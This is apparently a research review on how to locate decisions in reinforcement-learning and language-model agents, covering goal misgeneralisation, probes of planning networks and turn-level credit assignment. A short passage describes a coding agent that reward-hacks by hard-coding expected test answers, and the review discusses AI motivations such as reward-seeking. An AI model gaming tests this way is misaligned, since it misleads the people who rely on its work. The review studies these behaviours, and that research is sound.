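Kenton and colleagues think a trained policy generally can't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. They compare it to a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps operating it as before, although designers who knew of the change would have built a different thermostat. Likewise, a trained network no longer changes, but retraining it in a different environment would produce a different policy. Their definition of an agent requires this kind of adaptation, so the training process is an agent and the finished policy usually isn't.

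In the junction task, an agent that uses a lookup table repeats what was rewarded. If the designer swaps the prizes, the agent still turns right at J, and only retraining changes the turn to *left*.

The question is harder to answer for a network whose input shows the prizes and that was trained with them in many places. When the prizes swap places, the network may turn left without any change to its parameters. An analyst can describe this as the same rule applied to a new input, so that nothing has adapted, or model each map separately, so that the rule for choosing at J has changed along with the prizes. Kenton and colleagues accept that whether a variable counts as a decision depends on which variables the analyst includes.

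A network with memory could even adapt to a change it can't observe directly, after a few failed attempts. It seems that a frozen network can pass tests involving changes that its inputs reveal and its training prepared it for. Experiments are needed to find out which changes those are.

### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran experiments of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

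This is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new environment but earns little reward, and behaves as though it were pursuing a different reward. An agent that merely gets stuck or dies has instead lost its skills. By the previous test, the CoinRun agent adapts to changes in the obstacles but not to changes in the coin's position.

Other experiments gave similar results:

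- An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent received reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, it still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest.

A CoinRun level also has a wall at its right-hand end, so the agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time, which supports the explanation that it had learned to move right.

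The critic, which estimates state values during training, had learned something else. Its estimates were highest when the agent was just short of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Any measure that relies on learned values may therefore reflect a goal that the policy doesn't follow. Reward decomposition would not have helped. The coin was the only reward, so the "coin" component would have been high beside the wall even when no coin was there.

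Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why such a small share matters. They call a level distinguishing if an agent can score perfectly on the proxy goal and still lose a substantial amount of the true return. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing, a policy that follows the proxy everywhere can lose at most α on average. Training that stops anywhere within ε of the best possible average may therefore stop at that policy if α is no larger than ε.

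In their own grid worlds, standard training needed distinguishing levels to make up about 10% of the training levels in two tasks and 1% in a third, so the 2% from CoinRun does not hold generally. They also tested methods that pick training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese has moved, so the training program shows it more of those levels. The most advanced version worked at every nonzero share they tried, down to one level in 100,000, but it used the exact best return for each level. With estimated regret, the same method did worse than standard training in the keys-and-chests task.

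### The decision square

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters that controls a mouse searching a maze for cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes heads for the cheese and sometimes for the top-right corner.

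The mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest path between any two squares. The paths to the cheese and to the corner overlap at first, and Mini and colleagues call the square where they split the decision square. This defines a decision point by the agent's two possible destinations, without using action values or entropy. The definition depends on the analyst having guessed those destinations correctly.

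Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time, making about 38% fewer errors than always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner or far from the decision square, measured either along the path or in a straight line.

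An ideal maze-solver would ignore the straight-line distance and consider only the walk. The effect of straight-line distance might mean that the agent reacts to cheese that looks close, but the evidence is thin. The two distances from the decision square are strongly correlated, and leaving out either one lowers the accuracy by less than a percentage point. In four of 13 networks with different training regions, the straight-line distance had no effect or the opposite one.

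The network's activations provide a more direct test. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly matches the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They then overwrote those 11 with values from a different maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the choice mainly by carrying the cheese's position, though they carry something else as well.

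Mini and colleagues could also steer the agent by setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in a single channel, to a high value. This often sent the mouse towards the matching part of the maze. They measured their success by the geometric mean of the mouse's probability, at each step, of following the direct path to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Control was only partial, since at a constant 0.695 per step the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a detour about 3% of the time. Targets near the route to the corner were easier to reach. Moving the cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

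Mini and colleagues also recorded the layer's activations with and without cheese and subtracted the difference while the agent ran. This made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding the difference had no effect. With a similar edit for the corner, adding the difference made the agent more likely to head there, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to. The agent's pulls towards the cheese and the corner therefore seem to be partly separate, and the researchers could change both at once.

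These experiments show that the turn at the decision square depends on where the cheese is, so it isn't just a memorised movement. They don't show that the network pursues reward, which it never receives when it runs, or that it has a plan for the rest of the route.

### How far can behaviour identify a goal?

In the original junction task, every explanation of the right turn predicts the same behaviour, so altered versions of the task are needed to tell them apart. In the versions shown in the table, the agent can see the map and the prizes. The mirrored map puts the long road and its large prize on the left. In the last column, the prizes look the same as in the original, but the program credits 10 for turning left and 4 for the prize on the right, and the agent can find this out.

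| Explanation | Original | Mirrored map | Prizes swapped | Credit swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats *right* | right | right | right | right |
| Heads for the long road | right | left | right | right |
| Heads for the larger prize | right | left | left | right |
| Seeks the recorded reward | right | left | left | left |

Three tests are enough to tell these four explanations apart, but other explanations are possible. For example, if the larger prize is also the only yellow one, the agent may be heading for whatever is yellow, and checking this would require another test.

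Langosco and colleagues estimate the probability that an agent is goal-directed by comparing how likely its path is for an agent pursuing one of many possible goals with how likely it is for a mechanical rule that pursues none. In a small grid world, this probability was 0.9999 for an agent that went to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that got stuck. The same calculation gives a probability for each goal, but only for goals the analyst has listed, which here were the squares of the grid. They acknowledge that in large environments it is hard to say how plausible each goal is before observing the agent, and that the computation soon becomes impractical.

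Advanced AI systems present the same problem, with more possible explanations. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, notes that an AI might pursue reward, follow a mixture of context-dependent habits, or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal, and that all three can produce the behaviour that training favours. The essay treats a motivation as a model that helps predict the AI's decisions, and makes no claim about the mechanism inside. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that reward-seeking is a natural guess because it is a simple goal that needs no roundabout reasoning, but that the same is true of a family of related goals.

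*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* observes that people often fail to separate reward hacking from the motive behind it. If a coding agent writes the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem, it may want the reward, the appearance of success, or a passed test. To tell these motives apart, an analyst could tell the agent that such a program will pass the tests but earn no reward, and see what it does.

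It is easier to rule out a goal from an agent's behaviour than to confirm one. A single run past a visible coin is strong evidence against "get the coin", but even a thousand runs to a coin beside the wall don't rule out "move right". Ruling out a goal also depends on the agent being able to detect the change and having the skill to respond. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent trained on a coin in a fixed place might not recognise it elsewhere, and we can't tell from behaviour alone whether the agent failed to recognise the coin or was indifferent to it. This explanation is less likely for the maze network, because in Mini and colleagues' examples the channels tracked the cheese well outside its usual corner.

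## When is a decision made, and how long does it hold?

An agent that turns right at a junction may have settled on that turn two cells earlier. Researchers can't tell from its log, because the policy outputs one action per step whether the agent chooses afresh each time or carries out an earlier choice. Some designers build commitments into the agent, so the program can record when each one starts and ends. In other agents, researchers have to look for any commitment in the network's activations.

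### Committing to a course of action

The option is the standard form of a built-in commitment. It has three parts: a set of states in which it may start, a policy that picks the actions while it runs, and a stopping rule that gives the probability of ending it in each state. A higher-level policy chooses among the options, and chooses again only when the current one stops.

The location of a decision depends on when the agent's options stop. Suppose the agent in the junction task has two options, "always left" and "always right", and each runs until the episode ends. In C1, "always left" is worth 3.24 and "always right" 6.561. That gap of 3.32 makes C1 a critical state, although a single step left or right there makes no difference. If both options stop on reaching J instead, the gap in C1 is zero and the decision moves back to J.

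Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *NBDI*, draw on a theorem that an agent does no worse, on average, if it may drop an option whenever choosing afresh is worth more than carrying on. Suppose the agent picks between the two options by coin toss and has started "always left". At J, carrying on is worth 4 and a fresh toss is worth 6.05, so it should drop the option. It should also drop it earlier, in C2, where the values are 3.6 and 5.445, even though it could safely wait until J. The states where the theorem favours choosing afresh can therefore come well before the last chance to do so.

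### Choosing how long to repeat an action

The simplest commitment is to repeat one action. Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *TempoRL*, train an agent to choose an action a and then the number of steps j for which to hold it, up to a limit. The value of holding a for j steps is

Q(s, j | a) = E[r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^{j−1} r_{t+j−1} + γ^j V(s_{t+j})]

This speeds up learning because one update carries information about a reward back j steps. The agent also learns from every shorter stretch within the one it just completed, so holding an action for three steps gives six examples, including the full stretch.

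One test was a small grid with a cliff, where the shortest safe path has 16 steps: three up, ten right and three down. An ordinary agent makes 16 decisions on this path, while an agent that can commit needs only three, or four if each commitment is limited to seven steps. The new agent learned to reach the goal every time about 12 times sooner than standard Q-learning, and averaged 5.2 decisions per run over training, compared with 27.9. Part of this advantage came from a poor exploration schedule. When a constant 10% of actions were random, both agents collected nearly the same reward over training, but the new agent still averaged 5.1 decisions per run, compared with 17.1 for Q-learning.

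In larger tasks, the number of decisions depended on how much fine control the task needed. In Mountain Car, the agent made about 50 decisions per episode, a third as many as a standard agent. In LunarLander, it learned to make a new decision at almost every step.

These are the places where the agent changes its action or reaches the limit, and they are not always the places where its choice matters. In the junction task, the agent can choose *right* for five steps in C1 and collect the prize without another decision, so J is not on the list. In a winding corridor, every bend would be on the list, even though there is only one way to go.

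The values don't determine the number of decisions either. In C1, holding *right* for any number of steps from one to five is worth exactly 6.561. Biedenkapp and colleagues saw the number of decisions rise again late in training on the cliff grid because their program broke such ties at random. Always choosing the longest commitment would have kept the number down.

Committing to actions makes the number of decisions less sensitive to the length of a time step, but only if the limit is long enough. The table shows the minimum number of decisions on the cliff path when each original step is divided into shorter ones.

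| Length of a time step | One decision per step | Limit of 7 steps | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| One half | 32 | 5 | 3 |
| One tenth | 160 | 25 | 3 |

Many published decision counts already include a hidden commitment of this kind. In the Atari tests, even the standard agent held each action for four video frames, so it made only a quarter of the decisions that the game allows.

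### Stopping where demonstrators went different ways

Kim and colleagues wanted agents to reuse longer skills, such as moving a kettle or crossing part of a maze. Earlier methods cut recorded demonstrations into skills of fixed length, which can carry an agent straight past a crossroads. NBDI (short for novelty-based decision point identification) ends a skill when the current state and action are unusual in the demonstrations. If N(s, a) is the number of times that the demonstrators took action a in state s, the novelty is

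1/N(s, a) = 1/N(s) × 1/p(a|s)

where N(s) is the number of visits to the state and p(a|s) is the share of visits on which they took that action. At a crossroads with 100 visits, split evenly among four directions, each direction has a novelty of 0.04. In a corridor with 100 visits and one direction, the novelty is 0.01. But a corridor cell with only ten visits scores 0.1, more than the crossroads, so the rule also ends skills in places that are merely rare.

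Large tasks have too many states to count, so Kim and colleagues measure novelty by the error of a network that predicts what follows each action. They set the novelty threshold at roughly the 97th percentile and stop every skill after at most 30 steps. The method needs demonstrations of many tasks but, unlike InfoBot, it doesn't need a record of which goal each run pursued.

In a simulated kitchen, the agent with these skills completed all four subtasks, which none of the main comparison agents managed. It also did better than agents with fixed-length skills in two mazes and a block-stacking task. Kim and colleagues tested fixed lengths from 10 to 30 steps and none matched it, so the advantage didn't come only from average skill length. However, 69% to 83% of its skills, depending on the task, ran to the 30-step limit, so the limit, rather than novelty, usually triggered the choice of a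 new skill. The threshold also needed tuning, and a badly chosen one removed most of the benefit in the kitchen.

The method depends on demonstrators that were pursuing a goal. With noisy demonstrations from a mediocre policy, the maze agent still reached an easier goal in 22% to 28% of runs, while the fixed-length agent never did. Kim and colleagues found no meaningful decision points in data from a random walk or in random data from simulated walking robots. They explain that a random walker stays near its starting point, which lowers the prediction errors overall. A simpler reason is that a random walker tries every action about equally often everywhere, so p(a|s) is the same at a crossroads as in a corridor.

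### Reading a route before the agent takes it

An agent with no options may still plan ahead. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several researchers have studied DRC, a type of recurrent network that learns the game by trial and error without a built-in model of its rules. The version they studied most runs its three layers three times before each action and carries its activations over to the next step, which gives it time to form a plan and memory to store it.

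In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan with linear probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict a label from a network's activations. One probe predicts, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never". It multiplies the square's 32 activations by a set of weights for each of the five labels and picks the label with the highest total. With only 160 weights, the probe is far too simple to solve the puzzle, and a similar probe given only the board did much worse. The predicted directions usually join up into routes from boxes to targets before the agent has pushed anything.

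Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that such a probe could predict more than 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. For comparison, a typical solution to an easier level takes about 30 steps.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the route, but the network may not use that information to act. To test whether it does, researchers edit the activations so that the probe predicts a different route, then check whether the agent takes that route.

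Bush and colleagues did this in 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short one. At every step, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, along with a pattern pointing down the long route at its start. When they edited the last layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of cases and pushed the box along the long route in 80.6%. With random patterns of similar size, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

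Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, on standard levels and at arbitrary moments. For each of four probes, the table shows how well the probe predicts and how often editing its answer changed the agent's action to match. The best-case figure counts an edit as successful if it worked for at least one alternative direction or choice.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction (F1, %) | Effect of editing, average (%) | Effect, best case (%) |
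|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which box moves next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Which target gets a box next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The probe for the next box predicts about as well as the one for the agent's direction, and editing either representation has little effect. An analyst who had tested only prediction would have concluded that both were part of the plan. However, a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. These edits changed only one square, so the rest of the network may still have held the old route.

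The edits also show that the agent does not commit firmly to a route. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing, the network usually found a better route and switched to it. Bush and colleagues had to keep blocking the short route at every step. The network's plan is what the agent will do if nothing changes, and the network keeps revising it.

### What happens when the network gets more time?

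Both groups also made the agent wait before its first move while the network kept processing the same picture. Bush and colleagues gave it five extra steps, or 15 more passes through its layers, and the routes that their probes read predicted the agent's later actions steadily better. Taufeeque and colleagues report that six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. In levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, without it the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, before its plan was ready.

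The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which gives it more time to plan. Most of these circles come in the first few steps of a level, when the plan is unusually poor, and the plan improves faster during them than at other times. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also trained agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty, and these agents stood still instead of doing much of their circling. The agent is using the circles to complete a decision that it will carry out later, but they look like mistakes or leftover exploration because each step reduces its reward. An analyst who goes by action values would mark them as small errors.

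Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how the network settles on a route. Of its 96 channels (grids of activations that match the board), 59 store future movements. For example, a high value at a square in a "down" channel means a box there will go down. When the researchers erased what these channels had carried over from earlier steps, the success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased explains only part of the difference.

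The network extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. If two routes for a box are equally good, both are active at first. The channels for different directions suppress one another, and within a step or two the slightly stronger route switches the other off. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. This is about the closest anyone has come to timing a choice between equally good routes, and the choice can be made well before the box reaches the point where they split.

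If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a separate set of long-term channels stores the later movement until the first box has passed. The network can therefore decide on a push long before carrying it out, and make more urgent moves in the meantime.

### Looking ahead without committing

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines a network with a search through possible moves. They used the network alone, which picks a move in a single pass, without search. To find cases where the network was likely to need look-ahead, they kept about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. Each puzzle has one best line of play: the network's move, the opponent's reply and the network's next move, which they call the third move.

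The main technique, activation patching, copies the activations for one square from a slightly altered board into the network while it processes the original. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

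They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting one number in it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a larger effect than removing its other 4,095 numbers together. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network. The puzzles were selected to favour look-ahead, so these figures don't show how often the network uses it in ordinary play. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* finds that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead, but that its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

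The version of the network that Jenner and colleagues studied makes no lasting commitment to the moves it plans. It takes only the current board as input and stores nothing between moves, so it has to work out its third move again after the opponent replies. The Sokoban network does keep its plan from one step to the next.

Even within a single move, the plan may not determine what the network plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which it chose the correct move at an earlier layer but a different one at the end. Signs of look-ahead remained in these puzzles, where a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one example, cutting the link from the third move lowered the probability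 of the correct first move from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the plan was affecting the output even though the network chose a different move.

Most of these puzzles require a sacrifice, but the network's last layers favour safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. An intervention can therefore show that a plan influences an action without showing that the plan determines it.

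### A turn at J that depends on C1

Suppose a lamp in C1 is green when the long road and its large prize are on the right, and red when they are on the left. The agent can't see the lamp or the prizes from any other cell, so it has to remember the colour. It walks down the corridor the same way in both cases and then turns correctly at J. J is still the decision point as judged by effect on return, but the agent gets the information that determines the turn in C1.

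A probe on the agent's memory in C2 would probably predict the turn almost perfectly. But since the colour and the turn always go together, that accuracy wouldn't show whether the memory holds the lamp's colour or a choice already made. The probe might be reading a trace of the lamp that the policy never uses. To test whether the memory affects the turn, the analyst can copy it from a red run into a green run in C2, much as Mini and colleagues swapped activations between mazes. If the agent then turns left at J, the turn depends on something in that memory.

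The swap still doesn't show when the agent chose, because it replaces both the memory of the lamp and any choice already made. To separate them, the designer can add a second lamp in C2 that comes on in half of the episodes and reverses the meaning of the first, then train the agent with both. The agent can no longer settle the turn in C1, but it may settle it in C2 or carry the memory of both lamps to J and choose there. Just before J, the analyst edits only the memory of the first lamp. If the turn reverses, the agent had not yet settled it. If the turn stays the same, but editing the activations that represent the turn reverses it, the agent had chosen in C2.

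A similar test can measure how long the choice holds. The designer shows the agent a corrected lamp colour in C2 in some runs and at J in others. If a correction in C2 changes the turn but one at J does not, the choice became final somewhere between the two. The agent needs to have seen corrections in both places during training. Otherwise, it may ignore one at J because it has never learned what a lamp there means.

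## Where are the decisions of a language-model agent?

In the junction task, everyone agrees on what an action is. But a coding agent built on a language model writes thousands of tokens over dozens of turns, so the analyst has to settle what counts as one action before asking which actions were decisions.

### Tokens, sentences and turns

For a language-model agent, the state is the text so far, including the task, everything the agent has written and everything its tools have returned. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of any longer passage a, made of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on:

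π(a|s) = π(a₁|s) × π(a₂|s, a₁) × π(a₃|s, a₁, a₂) × …

The same language model is a policy over tokens, sentences and whole turns. After a token, the new state is the old text plus that token. After a turn, the environment also responds, for example by running a command and adding the output to the text.

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a program that crashes on one test. The program has a parser, which turns source text into a tree, and an optimiser, which simplifies the tree. The bug is in the parser. The agent lists the files, runs the test, and then writes in its third turn: "The crash is in the optimiser, but the tree it receives is already wrong. I'll open the parser." A command to open the parser follows. In later turns, the agent edits the file, reruns the test and submits its work. Suppose also that it fixes the bug 80% of the time if it opens the parser first and 20% of the time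 if it opens the optimiser first. Rerunning the third turn from successive points might give these figures:

| Rerun from | Opens the parser, % | Fixes the bug, % |
|---|---|---|
| The start of the turn | 60 | 56 |
| After "The crash is in the optimiser," | 60 | 56 |
| After "but" | 90 | 74 |
| After the first sentence | 95 | 77 |
| After the second sentence | 99.9 | 80 |

An analyst who works with turns will list the third turn, where the choice between two files changes the chance of success by 60 percentage points, and probably the turn with the edit. An analyst who works with sentences will list the first sentence, which adds 21 points, and may leave out the second, which adds three. An analyst who works with tokens will list "but", and one who chooses tokens by entropy will also list "I'll", which could have been "Let me", and many names in the edited code. An analyst who counts the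 reasoning as part of the state and reruns only the command will find no decision in the third turn.

Turns are a good unit for studying what the agent did, because the agent affects the outside world through its commands and messages. For studying reasoning, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (*Thought Anchors*, 2025) prefer sentences, because they are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to mix several steps.

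### How many turns matter?

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, measured this for a search agent, which answers factual questions with a search engine and a browser. Each action is a whole turn in which the agent searches, opens a page, reads the results or gives its answer. In one example, the agent has to find out where the writer Ruth Scurr's husband graduated, so it must first identify him.

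The criticality of a state is the standard deviation of the final reward across several actions sampled from the policy. After each sampled action, the run was completed greedily, always taking the most likely token. Among 294 states from 70 tasks, the choice of action had almost no effect on the reward in more than half, and the standard deviation was above 0.4 in about a tenth. If the reward is either 0 or 1, the standard deviation can be at most 0.5, and a value above 0.4 means that the rarer outcome followed more than a fifth of the sampled actions.

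A tenth of the 294 states is about 30, so at least 40 of the 70 tasks had no state that critical. Searching and opening pages mattered more than reading and answering, and early turns generally mattered more than late ones, but neither pattern was reliable enough to replace testing each state.

Sampling actions at every state is too slow for training, so Shen and colleagues use entropy as a proxy for criticality. They can't sum over every possible turn, so they estimate entropy by sampling a few turns and averaging −ln π per token. The more critical states had higher entropy (p = 0.002, Cliff's delta = 0.42). Ignoring ties, this effect size means that a randomly chosen high-criticality state has higher entropy than a randomly chosen low-criticality one about 71% of the time. The link is real but imprecise, much like the disputed link between entropy and importance for single tokens.

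CARL is a training method that modifies a standard one called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO runs the agent several times on the same question and gives every token in a run the same score, which is the run's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. CARL starts from one or more complete runs and branches off new ones, always at the state with the fewest sampled actions relative to its entropy, so uncertain states get more attempts. It estimates the value of a state by averaging over the branches below it, and calculates each action's advantage from these values.

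If the agent opens the parser once and the optimiser once, and these lead to average rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, the advantages of the two actions are 0.3 and −0.3. The method updates the model only on actions from states where the agent tried more than one action.

With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model and up to 32 actions per run, CARL had an average F1 score of 59.2 over seven question sets, compared with 57.4 for GRPO. CARL's updates used 72% fewer actions, although collecting the runs took about 23% more. With a limit of ten actions, CARL scored 58.4 and GRPO 57.0. Branching at random instead of by entropy gave 56.2, so choosing states by entropy helped. Giving each action the final reward of its run instead of its own advantage gave 52.9.

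Like other methods that choose candidates by entropy, CARL can miss a state where the agent is confidently wrong, because it rarely branches there.

### Why routine turns slow training

Giving one score to a whole run wastes data. Pernot and Retault calculate how much in terms of the decision density ρ (rho), which is the expected number of critical turns in a run divided by the total number of turns T.

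With a single score Â for the run, the update is proportional to

Â × (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T), where u_t = ∇ ln π(a_t|s_t)

Each u_t is the direction in parameter space that makes the action at turn t more likely. In a routine state, the expected score is the same number c whichever action the agent takes, so the turn's expected contribution is

c × Σ over a of π(a|s) ∇ ln π(a|s) = c × ∇ Σ over a of π(a|s) = c × ∇1 = 0

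The middle step uses the fact that π ∇ ln π equals ∇π, and the last that the probabilities always add up to 1.

Routine turns therefore teach the agent nothing on average, but they still affect each update. Suppose the agent is equally likely to run one test or the whole suite, and its chance of success is the same either way. Training makes whichever it picked more likely if the agent succeeds and less likely if it fails. These changes cancel out over many runs, but within one run every routine turn pushes the update in a random direction.

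The inverse-square-root law follows from adding up these pushes:

1. Keep the number of critical turns C fixed and add routine turns, so that T grows and ρ = C/T shrinks.
2. The expected update stays about the same size, since only critical turns contribute to it.
3. The variance of the update grows in proportion to T, so its standard deviation grows as √T. The signal-to-noise ratio, meaning the expected update divided by its standard deviation, falls as 1/√T.
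4. If each turn instead gets its own exact advantage, that advantage is zero in every routine state. Routine turns then add no noise, and the ratio doesn't fall.
5. The benefit of scoring each turn separately therefore grows as √T, which for fixed C is proportional to 1/√ρ.

Adding routine turns until a run is four times as long halves the signal-to-noise ratio, and averaging out the extra noise takes four times as many runs. Length alone does not have this effect, so in a long task where nearly every turn matters, a single score per run may work well enough without a second network to estimate values.

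Pernot and Retault tested the law in an artificial task called Diluted Doors. The agent passes through a fixed number of critical states, each with only one correct door, and L routine states follow each critical state. All paths out of a routine state lead to identical futures, so ρ is exactly 1/(1 + L). As ρ fell from 1 to 1/51, the signal-to-noise advantage of turn-by-turn scores grew from 2.3 times to 17.4 times. The fitted exponent was −0.508, compared with a predicted −0.5.

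The effect on training was much smaller. At ρ = 1, both methods needed about the same number of training steps to reach an average reward of 0.9. At ρ = 1/51, the single score needed 2.1 times as many steps as turn-by-turn scores. This comparison favours turn-by-turn scores because it leaves out the extra rollouts that the program used to estimate each state's value.

The square-root law is an upper limit for real agents. It assumes exact advantages, and any error in them brings noise back into routine turns. It also assumes that the agent still acts randomly in routine states. If the agent has learned to always run the whole suite, u_t is close to zero in those states and adds little noise. The study also included no language-model agents. The search-agent figures give a rough idea of the density of critical turns in practice. Under the law, the benefit is at most about 1.4 times its value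 at ρ = 1 if half of the turns are critical, and about 3.2 times if a tenth are.

### Separating the action from what follows

A mixture of successes and failures across runs doesn't show that the current action matters, because later turns may cause it. *Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that received a request needing a tool it didn't have yet, where the right response was to wait. In one group of runs, every reply at that point was a correct refusal with no tool call, so whether the agent waited could not explain why the final reward still varied between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.477.

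They therefore sample in two layers. The program keeps the text up to the chosen turn fixed, samples several actions, and runs several continuations of each. Each action's average reward estimates its value, and the variance of those averages measures how much the choice matters. Luck in the continuations inflates this variance, so they subtract the amount that luck alone would produce. This is the variance measure of Karino and colleagues, weighted by the policy's probabilities.

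Suppose four equally likely actions succeed with probabilities 0, 0, 1 and 1 in one state, and 0, ½, ½ and 1 in another. In each state, half of all runs succeed, but the variance between actions is 0.25 in the first and 0.125 in the second. Running each action only once can't reveal this difference. The search-agent study instead avoids later randomness by completing every run greedily, but this means judging each action by only one of its possible continuations.

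For Chen and colleagues, a state is critical if it meets three conditions:

- A local reward, measured within a few turns, captures everything about the action that affects the final return.
- Some action earns a clearly higher local reward, on average, than a reference policy does.
- The average local reward differs between the actions that the policy takes.

The third condition is related to how much training can increase local reward. If training may change the policy by only a small Kullback–Leibler divergence ε, the largest possible gain is about √(2εV), where V is the variance in local reward between actions.

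The researchers tested the method on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a set of tool-use tasks. They used two types of task, one where a tool is missing at first and one where a piece of information is missing. In both, the agent should hold back on the turn before the missing item arrives and act on the turn after. They measured V for each turn with Gemma 4, then trained separate copies of the model on each turn.

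| Missing item | Turn | Variance between actions | Accuracy before training, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Before it arrives | 0.010 | 14.0 | 9.5 |
| Tool | After it arrives | 0.027 | 14.0 | 28.3 |
| Information | Before it arrives | 0.036 | 43.5 | 47.3 |
| Information | After it arrives | 0.000 | 43.5 | 44.5 |

In both types of task, training worked better on the turn with the higher variance. The missing-tool result is convincing because the gain of 14 points was consistent across four training runs. The missing-information result is weak because the two turns differ by less than three points on 200 test items, and the lower-variance turn had only one training run. Choosing at random would also pick the better turn in both types of task one time in four. The variance doesn't predict the size of the gain, since the highest variance in the table goes with a gain of only 3.8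 points.

Which turn is critical also depends on the model. The researchers trained another model, Nemotron, on the turn before the missing tool arrives, and its score rose by 4.4 points.

### Where does the policy need to change?

Another approach is to find the states where the agent would act differently if it knew how the run turned out. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a method called RICL. A second language model reads what happened after a given state and writes a short piece of advice for that state. The program adds the advice to the agent's prompt and compares the action probabilities with and without it. An action that becomes more likely gets a positive advantage. The criticality of the state is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the improved policy from the original one, so a state is critical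 if the agent needs to change its behaviour a lot there.

The test was a corridor of ten cells with a key at the left end and a locked door at the right, small enough for the researchers to calculate the true advantages. RICL estimated them about as accurately from 10 runs as ordinary averaging of returns did from 1,000. By the true values, criticality peaked at the key, where the agent has to pick it up, and at an earlier cell, where the right move was towards the key but the untrained model tended to choose badly. RICL found both peaks. When the researchers showed a language model the run and asked it to name the critical state, it picked out only the key. Someone who knows the task can guess that the key matters, but finding the other peak requires knowing where this agent tends to go wrong.

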